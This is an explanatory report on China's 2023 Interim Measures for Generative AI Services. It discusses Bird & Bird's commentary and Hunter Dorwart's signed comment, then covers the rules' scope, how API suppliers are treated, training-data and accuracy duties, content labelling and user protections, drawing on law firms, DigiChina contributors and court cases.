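# Hunter Dorwart on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

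## Who is Hunter Dorwart, and what was the commentary about?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) are China's rules for companies whose publicly available software generates text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and data, published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft), a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final text has applied since 15 August 2023. The international law firm Bird & Bird published several explanations of the rules for its clients over the following year. Hunter Dorwart, a data protection lawyer, was an associate at the firm by August 2023. However, he is named on only one of the texts described below, and that text is mainly about a different proposal.

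### Dorwart's career

DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, lists Dorwart as a policy fellow on the global privacy team of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. There he analysed new bills, laws and regulatory actions around the world on personal data and the digital economy. Before that he worked with the US Federal Communications Commission on digital development and with the Telecommunications Industry Association, which sets technical standards. He also spent time at a small law firm and at the International Bar Association, where he helped coordinate a project on the legal implications of AI.

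He then joined Bird & Bird's Privacy & Data Protection Group in London. According to the firm's profile of him in Legal 500, a directory of lawyers, he has lived and worked in the US, Europe and China. He typically drafted privacy policies, reviewed contracts, audited compliance with the EU's data protection law and arranged cross-border data transfers. He was a privacy lawyer with China as one interest among several, and the firm's China data protection team was in Hong Kong, under a legal director named James Gong.

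### Which texts are his

Bird & Bird commented on the April draft soon after it appeared. The firm's July article on the final text, *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures* (Gong, 2023), links to those comments but does not name who wrote them. The article covers the rules under ten headings, from scope to penalties, and lists Gong as its only author. Conventus Law (2023) reposted it without naming an author.

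A longer practice note, Bird & Bird's *AI Governance in China*, followed in 2024. It first appeared on Practical Law, a service that publishes legal guides, and discusses the Interim Measures in the context of Chinese AI regulation as a whole. The note has no named author, and Gong is again the contact for readers.

The firm also made a podcast in October 2023, *Regulating AI* (Ng, Abbady and Bond, 2023), which compared the EU and China. Wilfred Ng spoke on China, Shima Abbady spoke on the EU, and Toby Bond asked the questions. Dorwart did not speak in it and nobody mentioned him.

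Nothing confirms that Dorwart wrote the Bird & Bird article or the Bird & Bird note. He may have contributed to either, since associates at law firms often draft what their seniors sign. The note and his signed comment both describe the AI rules as part of a larger Chinese framework for data governance, and both mention the same obscure standards on algorithm ethics and the labelling of training data. I think these similarities are only weak evidence that he worked on the note.

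Ng's spoken account of China's earlier rules follows the July article almost phrase by phrase, including the phrase "overarching trio" for the data laws, so people at the firm evidently drew on the same text.

*Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a detailed reading of the April draft, is a guest post by Yirong Sun and Jingxian Zeng. It could also be mistaken for Dorwart's work because it was published by the Future of Privacy Forum, Dorwart's former employer.

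The text Dorwart did sign is a short comment on a draft AI law. The DigiChina Project published the comment in its *Forum* on 23 August 2023, eight days after the Interim Measures took effect. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, had written the draft law as a model for a future statute covering AI in general. Dorwart asks how a general law would fit with companies' existing obligations, and mentions the generative AI rules only in passing, as one of several regulations on narrower subjects.

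Dorwart thought a company that already writes privacy policies, assesses the impact of its data processing and keeps records could easily fold some of the new duties into that work. He expected liability to be harder. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general data privacy law, divides responsibility between a company and the processors it entrusts with data. The scholars' draft instead used the categories of researcher, developer, provider and user, and Dorwart expected trouble for anyone writing a contract under both. He also expected overlapping filings and security assessments to make global compliance programmes harder to run. He added that the PIPL already had provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but to his knowledge nobody had enforced them.

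### The rules already in place

DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future* collected expert reactions to the April draft. One contributor, Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, found the draft unsurprising because the CAC had gained primary authority over online content in 2014. He said the draft's lists of prohibited content, its security requirements and its placing of liability on large service providers all echoed the CAC's earlier rules for other online services.

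The AI rules build on three general laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in effect since June 2017, covers network security. The Data Security Law of 2021 grades data by importance and sets the level of protection to match. The PIPL, also of 2021, requires companies to have a lawful basis for processing personal data, often the person's consent, and to collect no more than a stated purpose needs. None of these laws was written for AI, but the PIPL applies to a company that trains a model on personal data, whether or not any AI rule does.

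On top of these laws, the CAC had already issued two regulations on particular technologies. The first covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, posts or products a user sees next. The CAC published a draft in August 2021 and the final version that December, and the rules took effect in 2022. Creemers, writing in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), saw them as a new kind of content control. Chinese censors had long removed material and propagandists had long supplied it, but so much was now online that the order in which people saw it also mattered. The draft also addressed more ordinary complaints, such as apps that charged loyal customers more and dispatch systems that overworked delivery drivers.

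The Interim Measures reuse two parts of the recommendation rules. The first is the algorithm filing, in which a company registers details of its algorithm with the CAC. The second is the test for who must file (the public opinion test). It covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that could sway what large numbers of people think or bring them together to act.

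The second regulation, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Deepfakes and cloned voices were the main worry. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), the rules introduced real-name checks on users, labels on synthetic content and, for some services, security assessments to review their risks.

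On paper, the deep synthesis rules already covered chatbots. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, observed in the DigiChina collection that the April draft applied to almost exactly the same outputs, with "code" replacing "virtual scenes". Sheehan explained that the CAC was writing another regulation three months after the last one took effect because the drafters of the earlier rules had listed text as an output but had been thinking about faked pictures and sound. Then ChatGPT arrived, Chinese companies hurried to build competitors, and the CAC wanted rules that dealt with text properly.

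Comments on the April draft closed on 10 May. Seven government departments, including the CAC, issued the final text on 10 July, and Liu (2023), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives 13 July as the publication date. The final text was narrower in scope than the draft and in places milder. The rules became binding just over four months after the first draft.

### Three stages and three pillars

The Bird & Bird note is the broadest piece of the commentary because it offers an explanation of why Chinese AI regulation looks the way it does. It divides the history of that regulation into three stages.

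According to Bird & Bird, the government focused on planning from 2017 to 2020 and left industry to regulate itself. It created an advisory committee and a planning office led by the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out a 2017 national AI plan. Trade bodies such as the Shenzhen AI Industry Association drew up voluntary conventions, but no regulator issued a binding rule specifically for AI.

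Between 2020 and 2022 the state turned to voluntary technical standards. In August 2020 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards, and expert committees began drafting them. One was TC260, the information security committee, whose later work gives the Interim Measures much of their practical detail. Bird & Bird says there were no binding AI rules in these years partly because legislators were still finishing the Data Security Law and the PIPL, after which regulators could write narrower AI rules.

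The third stage, from 2022, is the one in which the CAC issued binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

The stages overlapped more than Bird & Bird's dates indicate. The recommendation rules came out in December 2021, in the middle of the standards stage, and the standard on labelling training data that the firm lists under that stage dates from 2023. The firm acknowledges that TC260 kept writing standards after the binding rules arrived. Because regulators kept using the older tools, the scheme works better as a description of which tool they relied on most at a given time.

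Bird & Bird's account also offers little on the regulators' motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the recommendation and deep synthesis rules to long-standing Communist Party concerns about what people create and spread online, which officials, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies then helped turn into regulation. Bird & Bird's account of the data laws helps explain why binding AI rules came when they did. Carnegie's account is more convincing on why these technologies were regulated first, and it fits the content of the rules.

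The note's three pillars are the subjects that the rules deal with:

- **Content.** Regulators want to be able to trace AI-generated material to its source and follow its spread, and they want providers, the companies offering the service, to keep prohibited material out of circulation. Services that meet the public opinion test carry heavier duties.
- **Data protection.** The AI rules add little here. Bird & Bird calls their provisions "essentially a restatement" of the PIPL, which already governs any company that handles personal data. The deep synthesis rules, for instance, deal with consent for tools that edit a person's face or voice.
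- **Algorithms.** Companies must file information about certain algorithms, assess their security, prevent discrimination and explain to users how the service works. Bird & Bird regards the separate treatment of algorithms as distinctive to China, and traces the security assessments back to a certification scheme for networks in the early 2000s.

In practice, the first and third pillars are hard to separate. The public opinion test appears under both and determines which companies must file their algorithms. Much of what the note classes as algorithmic governance therefore supervises content by regulating the algorithms that produce it.

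The note's most useful distinction is between horizontal and vertical rules. The PIPL is horizontal because it applies to anyone who handles personal data, for whatever purpose. The AI regulations are vertical because each covers one technology and adds duties for the companies that offer it. Bird & Bird explains the preference for vertical rules by saying they are less likely to stifle the industry as a whole. In the podcast, Ng similarly contrasted the EU's AI Act, which sorts a wide range of systems by risk, with Chinese measures aimed only at generative AI.

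Sheehan's assessment in the DigiChina collection was more mixed. A vertical rule can be precise, but regulators must write a new one each time the technology shifts, which Sheehan compared to whack-a-mole. The approach is workable because regulators can reuse their tools. The CAC created the algorithm filing for recommendation systems, used it again for deep synthesis and then included it in the April draft, which helps explain how it produced that draft so quickly. The approach burdens companies whose product falls under several regulations at once, which was also one of Dorwart's worries in his signed comment.

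### The general AI law that has not come

Bird & Bird expected the vertical rules to lead to a general AI law. It cited the 2023 legislative work plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, which listed such a law. The note is inconsistent about timing, with the law expected "in the near future" in one passage and "in the coming years" in another.

Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the State Council listed a draft AI law again in 2024, but as a preparatory project for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Bird & Bird was more cautious a year later, writing in a country guide accurate to 30 June 2025 that there was no official draft, that the three drafts by scholars had only academic value, and that a final law might take years.

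The legislature had still published no official draft of a general AI law by August 2026, according to Legal 500, although AI legislation was in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. Tan (2026), in *China's AI Regulation Shift*, describes the 2025 plan to consolidate the rules as scrapped in favour of targeted ones. The two accounts differ on whether a general law is still planned, but they agree that companies now face a collection of separate rules, as does DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026).

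China's closest equivalent to a general AI law is one article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for companies. Meanwhile, China has added more targeted rules. Regulations on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, on ethics review in March 2026 and on AI companions in July 2026. Bird & Bird also predicted more rules of this kind, and that forecast has proved much more accurate than the one about a general law.

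The history of the PIPL suggests that a work plan or a scholars' draft is a poor guide to the timing of a law. According to DigiChina's introduction to the August 2023 forum, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort then stalled for years. The PIPL took effect in 2021 and kept little of the 2005 text.

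## Which services do the rules cover, and what did the final text leave out?

Article 2 sets the scope of the rules, and the CAC rewrote it between April and July 2023. The April draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as to services for the public in mainland China (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Under that wording, a university laboratory would have had to follow the rules even for a model that nobody outside the laboratory could use.

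Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. According to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it expressly excludes companies, research institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public.

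The change may be smaller than the English translation suggests. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, one of the draft's translators, pointed out in the DigiChina collection that every later article of the draft placed duties on providers of products and services, which seemed to leave researchers out. The Chinese sentence can also mean "those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public", in which case the contradiction largely disappears. Still, companies reading the draft in April could not safely rely on that narrower reading. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, thought the express exclusion greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models and would reassure companies that wanted AI tools for their own staff.

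The CAC also shortened the definition of the technology. The draft listed code among the outputs and included content generated from "rules", but the final definition mentions neither. Coding tools probably still count, because the list ends with "other content" and code is a kind of text. Software that fills in templates by fixed rules, without a model, is more likely to be excluded.

### What the Bird & Bird article places outside the rules

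Gong concludes that an organisation that only develops generative AI, and offers nothing to the public, does not have to comply. Once a company launches a public product, however, it becomes a provider, and its duties extend to how it trained the model.

The article also excludes overseas organisations that serve only users outside China. *China Compass, Summer 2024* (2024), from the accounting firm PwC, describes a broader exclusion that covers any service for the public outside China. That reading fits the text better because Article 2 bases coverage on where the public is, so a Chinese developer that sells only abroad should also be exempt.

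Gong's other exemption concerns news and publishing, film and television, and the arts. Where the state has separate rules on using generative AI for these activities, those rules take precedence, and Gong expects the departments in charge to tighten control of their own fields. The word "exemption" overstates this, because a newspaper's public chatbot is still regulated, and the Interim Measures apply to it if no special rule exists. Article 2 leaves open whether a provider must also follow the Interim Measures on points that a special rule does not address.

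### Foreign services

A foreign company that does serve the public in China has to comply. If it does not, under Article 20 the CAC notifies other authorities, which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The April draft had no such article. Gong mentions the power without describing the measures, but Duan and colleagues expect authorities to block the service's website and apps.

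The law firm Covington noted on its blog Inside Privacy (2023) that Article 20 does not let Chinese regulators supervise a foreign provider directly, for instance by auditing it. The pressure on foreign providers comes from the threat of losing the Chinese market. Covington also found nothing in the Interim Measures that expressly forbids Chinese companies or consumers from using a foreign service.

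Commentators disagree about how much contact with China brings a foreign provider under the rules. In the Bird & Bird podcast, Ng described a provider abroad that actively targets an audience inside China. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think it is enough that the public in China can access the service. Article 2 does not include either test.

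The disagreement matters for a service that tries to keep Chinese users out and fails. OpenAI did not accept ChatGPT registrations from China, but Sun and Zeng report that sellers soon offered ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao. OpenAI would be outside the rules on Ng's test but might be covered on the accessibility test. This makes little practical difference to OpenAI, because the likely sanction is to block a service it was not offering in China.

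Chinese companies that build on foreign models face greater risk. Duan and colleagues warn that a domestic company that embeds a foreign model in a public product must comply itself, and that authorities can punish it directly. Chinese app developers faced similar pressure before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to two other Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The operator's notice to developers cited missing licences and the deep synthesis rules, so the removals did not depend on Article 20.

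### Who counts as "the public"?

Gong notes that the meaning of "public" (公众) is in question but does not try to settle it. Two Covington lawyers, Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, had already asked in the DigiChina collection whether the draft meant only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses. The official question-and-answer document on the final rules does not clarify the term. In the copy posted as Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the answer on scope only repeats Article 2.

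Lawyers mostly agree that the rules don't cover a company's internal tools. Duan and colleagues take this view, as does Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*. Covington's *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg* (2023) accepts that the rules may exclude internal use, but it expects regulators to interpret "the public" case by case and warns that the boundary could blur. This could happen if a company opens a staff tool to contractors and later to customers.

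It is less clear whether the rules cover sales to business customers. Before the final text appeared, Sun and Zeng asked whether they would cover a service licensed to a single Chinese company for its internal use. They think the new exclusion partly answers this. They also report that the CAC's public WeChat account carried an expert opinion supporting internal use and "vertical supply" of the technology among the organisations that Article 2 lists. That suggests a supplier can sell to a company without counting as serving the public. The opinion does not bind the CAC, but the CAC presumably would not have published it if it strongly disagreed.

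PwC also reads the rules narrowly, saying they exclude services "limited to certain persons or for internal use". It says the Interim Measures clarify this, but the phrase "limited to certain persons" has no equivalent in Article 2 and is PwC's inference.

解 and 赵 look instead at what the customer does with the product. If a business buys it and uses it to serve an open-ended group of people, as with a customer service bot, they think regulators are still fairly likely to treat it as a service to the public. They say trial versions may also count as public once enough people use them, even if the developer calls the release a test.

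This approach fits the wording best, because Article 2 depends on who receives the service and does not mention who signs the contract. But it leaves one large group of products in doubt. Suppose a company sells a drafting tool to a thousand businesses, and only their employees can log in. PwC's reading would probably exclude the tool, since each licence is limited to certain people. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide updated in 2026, instead gives "public within the PRC" a "very wide interpretation" and advises that a company offering AI to "external users" in China may need to pass security assessments and make filings. A business customer's employees are external users, so this advice would apply to the drafting tool.

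After three years of practice, "the public" still has no definition, and the term has become more important. Sun and Zeng suspected that later AI rules might also cover services not offered to the public, since the scholars' draft AI law of August 2023 did not appear to exclude them. But according to DLA Piper, the 2026 rules on AI companions and a 2026 draft on virtual avatars both apply to services offered to the public in China.

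A service outside the Interim Measures may still fall under older rules. Sun and Zeng read the regulations on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms as covering services for individuals, companies and the public alike.

### Who answers for a model supplied through an API?

Many AI apps send users' questions to another company's model through an API and display the reply. Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through "programmable interfaces and other means". Gong infers that the rules may apply to a company that runs no AI service of its own and only gives others access to one. Ng is more definite, saying that the rules cover both the model's developer and the company that builds it into an app.

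But supplying an API does not by itself make a company a provider, because the definition depends on "generative AI services", which Article 2 limits to services for the public. Covington therefore adds the condition that the public in China uses the service. Whether the rules cover business sales is disputed, and that dispute includes the case of a supplier whose only customer uses the model internally.

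Toner had objected to Article 5 of the April draft, which made a company offering an API responsible as the producer of whatever the product generated. Toner found this appealingly simple compared with the EU's long struggle over the same problem, but expected it to cause trouble in practice. A model's developer should answer for some faults, Toner argued, but not for those caused by a customer's choices about how to design an app or restrict its users. Under the draft, for example, the model's supplier would be liable if a children's homework app failed to block obviously unsuitable requests. Toner disclosed a seat on the board of OpenAI, which sells API access, but the objection applies equally to a Chinese supplier.

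The final text only partly addresses the objection. API suppliers still count as providers, and Article 9 still makes providers responsible as producers of content. The CAC did replace the draft's new label, "generated content producers", with a category from its 2019 rules on online content. Sun and Zeng consider the 2019 category slightly clearer but an awkward fit, because users prompt the content.

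More usefully for suppliers, Article 9 now requires providers to sign agreements with registered users on each side's rights and obligations. Users can be organisations, and Inside Privacy interprets the article as requiring a contract with the company that deploys the service. A supplier could use the contract to make an app maker filter requests, or to recover its losses if the app maker did not. But Sun and Zeng point out that a provider cannot shift all its liability by contract, since Article 9 itself places responsibility on the provider. A regulator can still pursue the supplier even if the contract makes the app maker cover the losses.

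The deep synthesis rules, which gave the CAC a more precise model, distinguish companies that provide a service from companies that give it technical support. The Interim Measures call both "providers", and Covington found nothing in the text on how the two kinds of company should divide the work of compliance.

Regulators have since partly answered this through their registration procedures. Under the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an app that calls an already filed model through an API goes through a separate registration if it serves the public and meets the public opinion test. By 30 June 2025, officials had registered 439 generative AI services nationally and recorded another 233 API-based applications or functions locally, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).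 The maker of such an app therefore has to account for its own product before launch, which removes some of the unfairness Toner described. Registration does not determine who is at fault if the app later produces something unlawful.

### Four services compared

The table applies Article 2 and the lawyers' readings to four imaginary services.

| Service | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's coding assistant, open only to its own programmers | Not covered | The company uses the technology but offers no service to the public. |
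| A chatbot that anyone in mainland China can use | Covered | The public in China receives generated content directly. |
| A model supplied through an API to a Chinese app maker | Covered if the app is open to the public; uncertain if only businesses use it | Article 22 includes APIs, but nobody has defined "the public". |
| A foreign chatbot not offered in China | Not covered | Its users are outside China. |

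The coding assistant stays outside the rules whether the company built it or bought it. But a seller that offers the same assistant to hundreds of Chinese companies faces the same uncertainty as the seller of the drafting tool, and if it lets any programmer in China sign up, it is a provider.

A public app that uses a model through an API falls under the rules even if the model runs abroad. PwC adds that sending users' data to a foreign model can also trigger China's rules on data exports.

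The foreign chatbot is the least likely of the four to be covered, as long as it has no users in China. If people there start using it through borrowed or bought accounts, it would still fall outside the rules under Ng's targeting test, but it might be covered under Sun and Zeng's accessibility test.

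## What must providers do about training data, generated content and users?

Article 7 sets out a provider's duties during pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text or images, and during the later training that tunes it for use. The provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources. The April draft applied this requirement only to data, so a company that builds on someone else's model now also has to consider where that model came from.

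The Interim Measures do not explain what makes a source of training data lawful. Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, gives a Beijing lawyer's advice, which depends on how the company obtained the data. A company that scrapes public web pages should not disrupt the site, bypass its technical protections or build a substitute for it. A company that buys data should check that the seller had the right to sell it. A company that trains on its customers' inputs should tell them, keep records of their authorisation and give them a convenient way to opt out.

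### Copyright and personal information in training data

The April draft required that training data not contain "content infringing intellectual property rights". In the DigiChina collection, Toner called this requirement opaque because developers scrape data from across the web, and the copyright status of much of it is unclear. Article 7 of the final Measures instead bars providers from infringing other people's rights. This shifts the focus from the dataset's contents to the provider's conduct, but it doesn't settle whether training on a copyrighted work without permission is infringement.

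The reported court cases do not settle the question either, because they give little guidance to a developer that trains a general model on a million books. In one, a Hangzhou platform let users upload pictures of the superhero Ultraman, train models on them and share the models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that the platform had not directly created or distributed the infringing images, but held it liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken the necessary precautions. An appeal court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. Ding describes a Guangzhou judgment that also held a provider liable for infringing output because it had not taken reasonable care.

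A national standard on generative AI goes further than the Interim Measures. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the standard by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes procedures for keeping copyrighted works and personally identifiable information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

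Article 7 requires providers that use personal information to have the person's consent or another basis provided by laws or administrative regulations. The draft had almost the same rule. Caroline Meinhardt, another DigiChina contributor, thought the draft's data rules called large-scale web scraping into question, since a company cannot ask everyone named on a web page for consent. The other legal bases weaken this objection, but the developer still has to find one that fits. According to the Bird & Bird note, the same requirement covers user inputs and model outputs that contain personal data.

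Developers also pay people to label examples or grade answers for the model to learn from. Article 8 requires clear, specific and workable labelling rules, training for the labellers, and spot checks on their work. After the draft, the CAC slightly strengthened this duty by requiring providers to assess labelling quality and supervise the labellers. A provider can reasonably comply because it controls this work, unlike the accuracy of billions of sentences written by strangers.

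### Does the provider have to guarantee accuracy?

The April draft required providers to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", in the translation by Huang and colleagues. The final text, in AGORA's copy, requires them to "employ effective measures" to increase those qualities. The CAC made the same change to the rule on output. The draft said that generated content "shall be true and accurate", while Article 4 calls for effective measures to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content", taking account of the type of service.

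Gong's July 2023 article for Bird & Bird misses both changes. Gong writes that providers are responsible for "ensuring" that generated content is accurate and truthful, and that training data is accurate, truthful, objective and diverse. By contrast, Ge, Calais and Warren (2023), in *Regulating Generative AI* for the law firm Allen & Overy, took the new wording as an acknowledgement that providers cannot guarantee accurate output with current technology. Hogan Lovells' *China finalizes generative AI regulation* similarly says that the CAC no longer demands "a standard of perfection". Sun and Zeng describe a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct.

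The text clearly supports the other three readings. A single wrong date in a chatbot's answer would have broken the draft rule. Under the final version, it is not a breach in itself, though it might be a sign that the provider's precautions are poor. Gong says that the final version relaxes some requirements, but the article's account of accuracy describes the draft.

Article 4 of the final text gives Gong's reading some support. It still bans "fake and harmful information" outright, where the draft had banned "false information". A false rumour that causes a panic would therefore remain prohibited however careful the provider had been, but an invented footnote probably would not, unless a regulator interpreted harm very broadly.

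Critics had argued that nobody could comply with the draft. Toner thought it might push Chinese developers to build better filters, but that they would more probably struggle to assemble datasets large enough to compete internationally. Sun and Zeng argue that dependence on internet data makes it "practically impossible" to guarantee the data's quality. The Carnegie Endowment also thought the accuracy requirement for data and output might be impossible to meet.

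Filtering the data would not have been enough. Kimball Chen pointed out in the DigiChina collection that language models learn patterns in text and are not trained to tell truth from falsehood. Chen also found the draft's idea of truth unclear, because an answer can be correct in every sentence and still mislead by omission. Sheehan added that "true and accurate" makes sense for text but not for AI-generated images. It is hard to say, for example, what would make a picture of a dragon accurate.

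The CAC's revision addresses most of this. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes in the final text to comments from legal experts and companies, including Baidu and SenseTime. But the Interim Measures do not define "effective", so a provider cannot tell from them how much filtering or testing is enough.

The Hangzhou Internet Court has since given a partial answer. In 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave false information about a campus. When the user objected, it repeated the claim and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the case in December 2025, as lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

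The court read Article 4 as requiring providers to take care, not to guarantee correct answers. It said that a provider of a general chatbot could not technically review every answer for accuracy. The provider still had to use industry-standard technical measures and make its service at least as reliable as the market average. It also had to warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, with extra warnings on professional questions about personal safety or property. The court would expect more of services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship.

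The judgment is strong evidence against Gong's wording, but it decided only a claim for compensation, and the CAC could still take a stricter view when it inspects a provider. The user had also suffered no real loss, since the false information had not affected any later decision, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers consider it unsettled what a court would require if a false answer led to a death or psychological harm.

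### Banned content and correction

The CAC did not soften the political content rules in the same way. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG summarises the approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, among other categories, and this ban does not mention "effective measures". The final text dropped the draft's ban on content that might upset "economic order or social order", but added a ban on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The Hangzhou court also said that providers have stricter duties to review harmful and illegal content than content that is merely inaccurate.

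Compliance with the content rules is difficult because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Paul Triolo argued in the DigiChina collection that the keyword blocking used on Chinese websites would not work on such models. He expected companies to control the training data and to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model towards some answers and away from others. The content rules therefore also affect how developers train their models, even though the banned material and the data rules are set out in separate articles.

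Sun and Zeng noticed that Article 4 covers the use of generative AI as well as its provision, and so appears to bind users too. The draft applied these content rules only to the provision of products and services.

Providers must take effective measures to prevent discrimination at every stage, from designing the algorithm and choosing data to running the service. The final text added health to a list of grounds that already included ethnicity, belief, sex and age. It dropped a separate article that had banned outright the generation of discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex. Gong correctly describes the remaining duty to take measures in the section on training, but in the section on content again refers to ensuring that output is not discriminatory.

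When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to promptly stop generating the content, stop its transmission and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report it to the authorities. The April draft had allowed three months for retraining or similar steps to prevent the content from reappearing.

Hogan Lovells says removing the draft's three-month deadline gives providers flexibility, which is true of the timetable. Article 14 also names retraining as a way to correct the model, so Sun and Zeng go too far in saying that it "merely" requires stopping, removing and reporting the content. The more important relief is that Article 14 covers only illegal content. The draft's deadline applied to any output that broke its rules, including inaccurate output, so an ordinary factual error could have obliged a company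 to act within three months to prevent a repeat.

### Labels on AI output

Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other generated content in line with the deep synthesis rules. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out how to do this with explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data.

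Providers must add an explicit label to content from the kinds of service listed in the deep synthesis rules. A chatbot can show a notice beside its text or put one at the beginning, middle or end of the text. Audio needs a spoken notice or a recognisable sound pattern, unless the interface shows a notice. Video needs a notice on the opening screen or around the player. If users can download the content, the file must also carry the explicit label.

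The implicit label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. It must record that the content is synthetic, who provided the service and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. A mandatory national standard specifies details such as the colour, clarity and placement of explicit labels, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The standard defines providers to include those who serve the public through an API, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

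Platforms where people post content have to check it too:

- If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform says that it may be.
- If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected.

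App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check their labelling materials. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

These rules are far more precise than Article 12, but they still leave gaps. A user can ask for output without an explicit label, and the provider may supply it after setting out the user's labelling duties in the service agreement, but must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Metadata is also easy to lose, since a screenshot does not copy it. In such cases the system depends on an honest user or on the platform's detection software.

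Regulators have been checking compliance. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other services had tightened their review of training data and output and stepped up labelling during a CAC campaign. The CAC counted more than 5.61 million pieces of content removed, but that total also includes false information, impersonation and vulgar material, so it gives little indication of how many providers had failed to label their output.

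### Duties to users

The CAC rewrote most of the draft's rules on users.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Providers must require real identity information | No provision |
| Profiling | No profiling from users' inputs or usage | No provision |
| Sharing inputs | Banned unless other laws provide otherwise | Banned if illegal |
| Requests about personal data | Correct, delete or mask it | Access, copy, correct, supplement or delete it |
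| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect users in general | Protect minors |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service | Respond with measures such as warnings, limits or suspension; keep records and report |

Gong correctly reports that the real-name rule was dropped. This probably makes little practical difference. Hogan Lovells warns that the Cybersecurity Law may still require real names, depending on the service, and the deep synthesis rules have their own identity checks.

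Dropping the draft's ban on profiling matters more. Sun and Zeng think it gives providers more freedom to build profiles from what users type. For example, a chatbot company could infer a user's interests from months of conversations. The PIPL still applies to such profiling, and Article 11 of the Interim Measures prohibits collecting unnecessary personal information. Providers must also keep users' inputs and usage records confidential, and may not illegally retain records that reveal who a user is.

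Article 11 requires providers to deal promptly with individuals' requests about their personal information. Meinhardt had asked how a company could promise to change its pool of training data whenever someone requested a correction or deletion, and the final text does not explain how. It also does not specify whether providers must remove a person's details from a trained model, which is much harder than deleting a stored conversation.

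Providers must offer an easy way to complain, publish the process and the time limits for replying, and report the outcome. Users can also complain directly to the authorities.

Article 10 requires providers to prevent addiction only among "minor users", as Ge and colleagues and Hogan Lovells both report. Gong's Bird & Bird article is wrong about who is protected, because it says that providers must prevent excessive dependence on their services and doesn't mention age.

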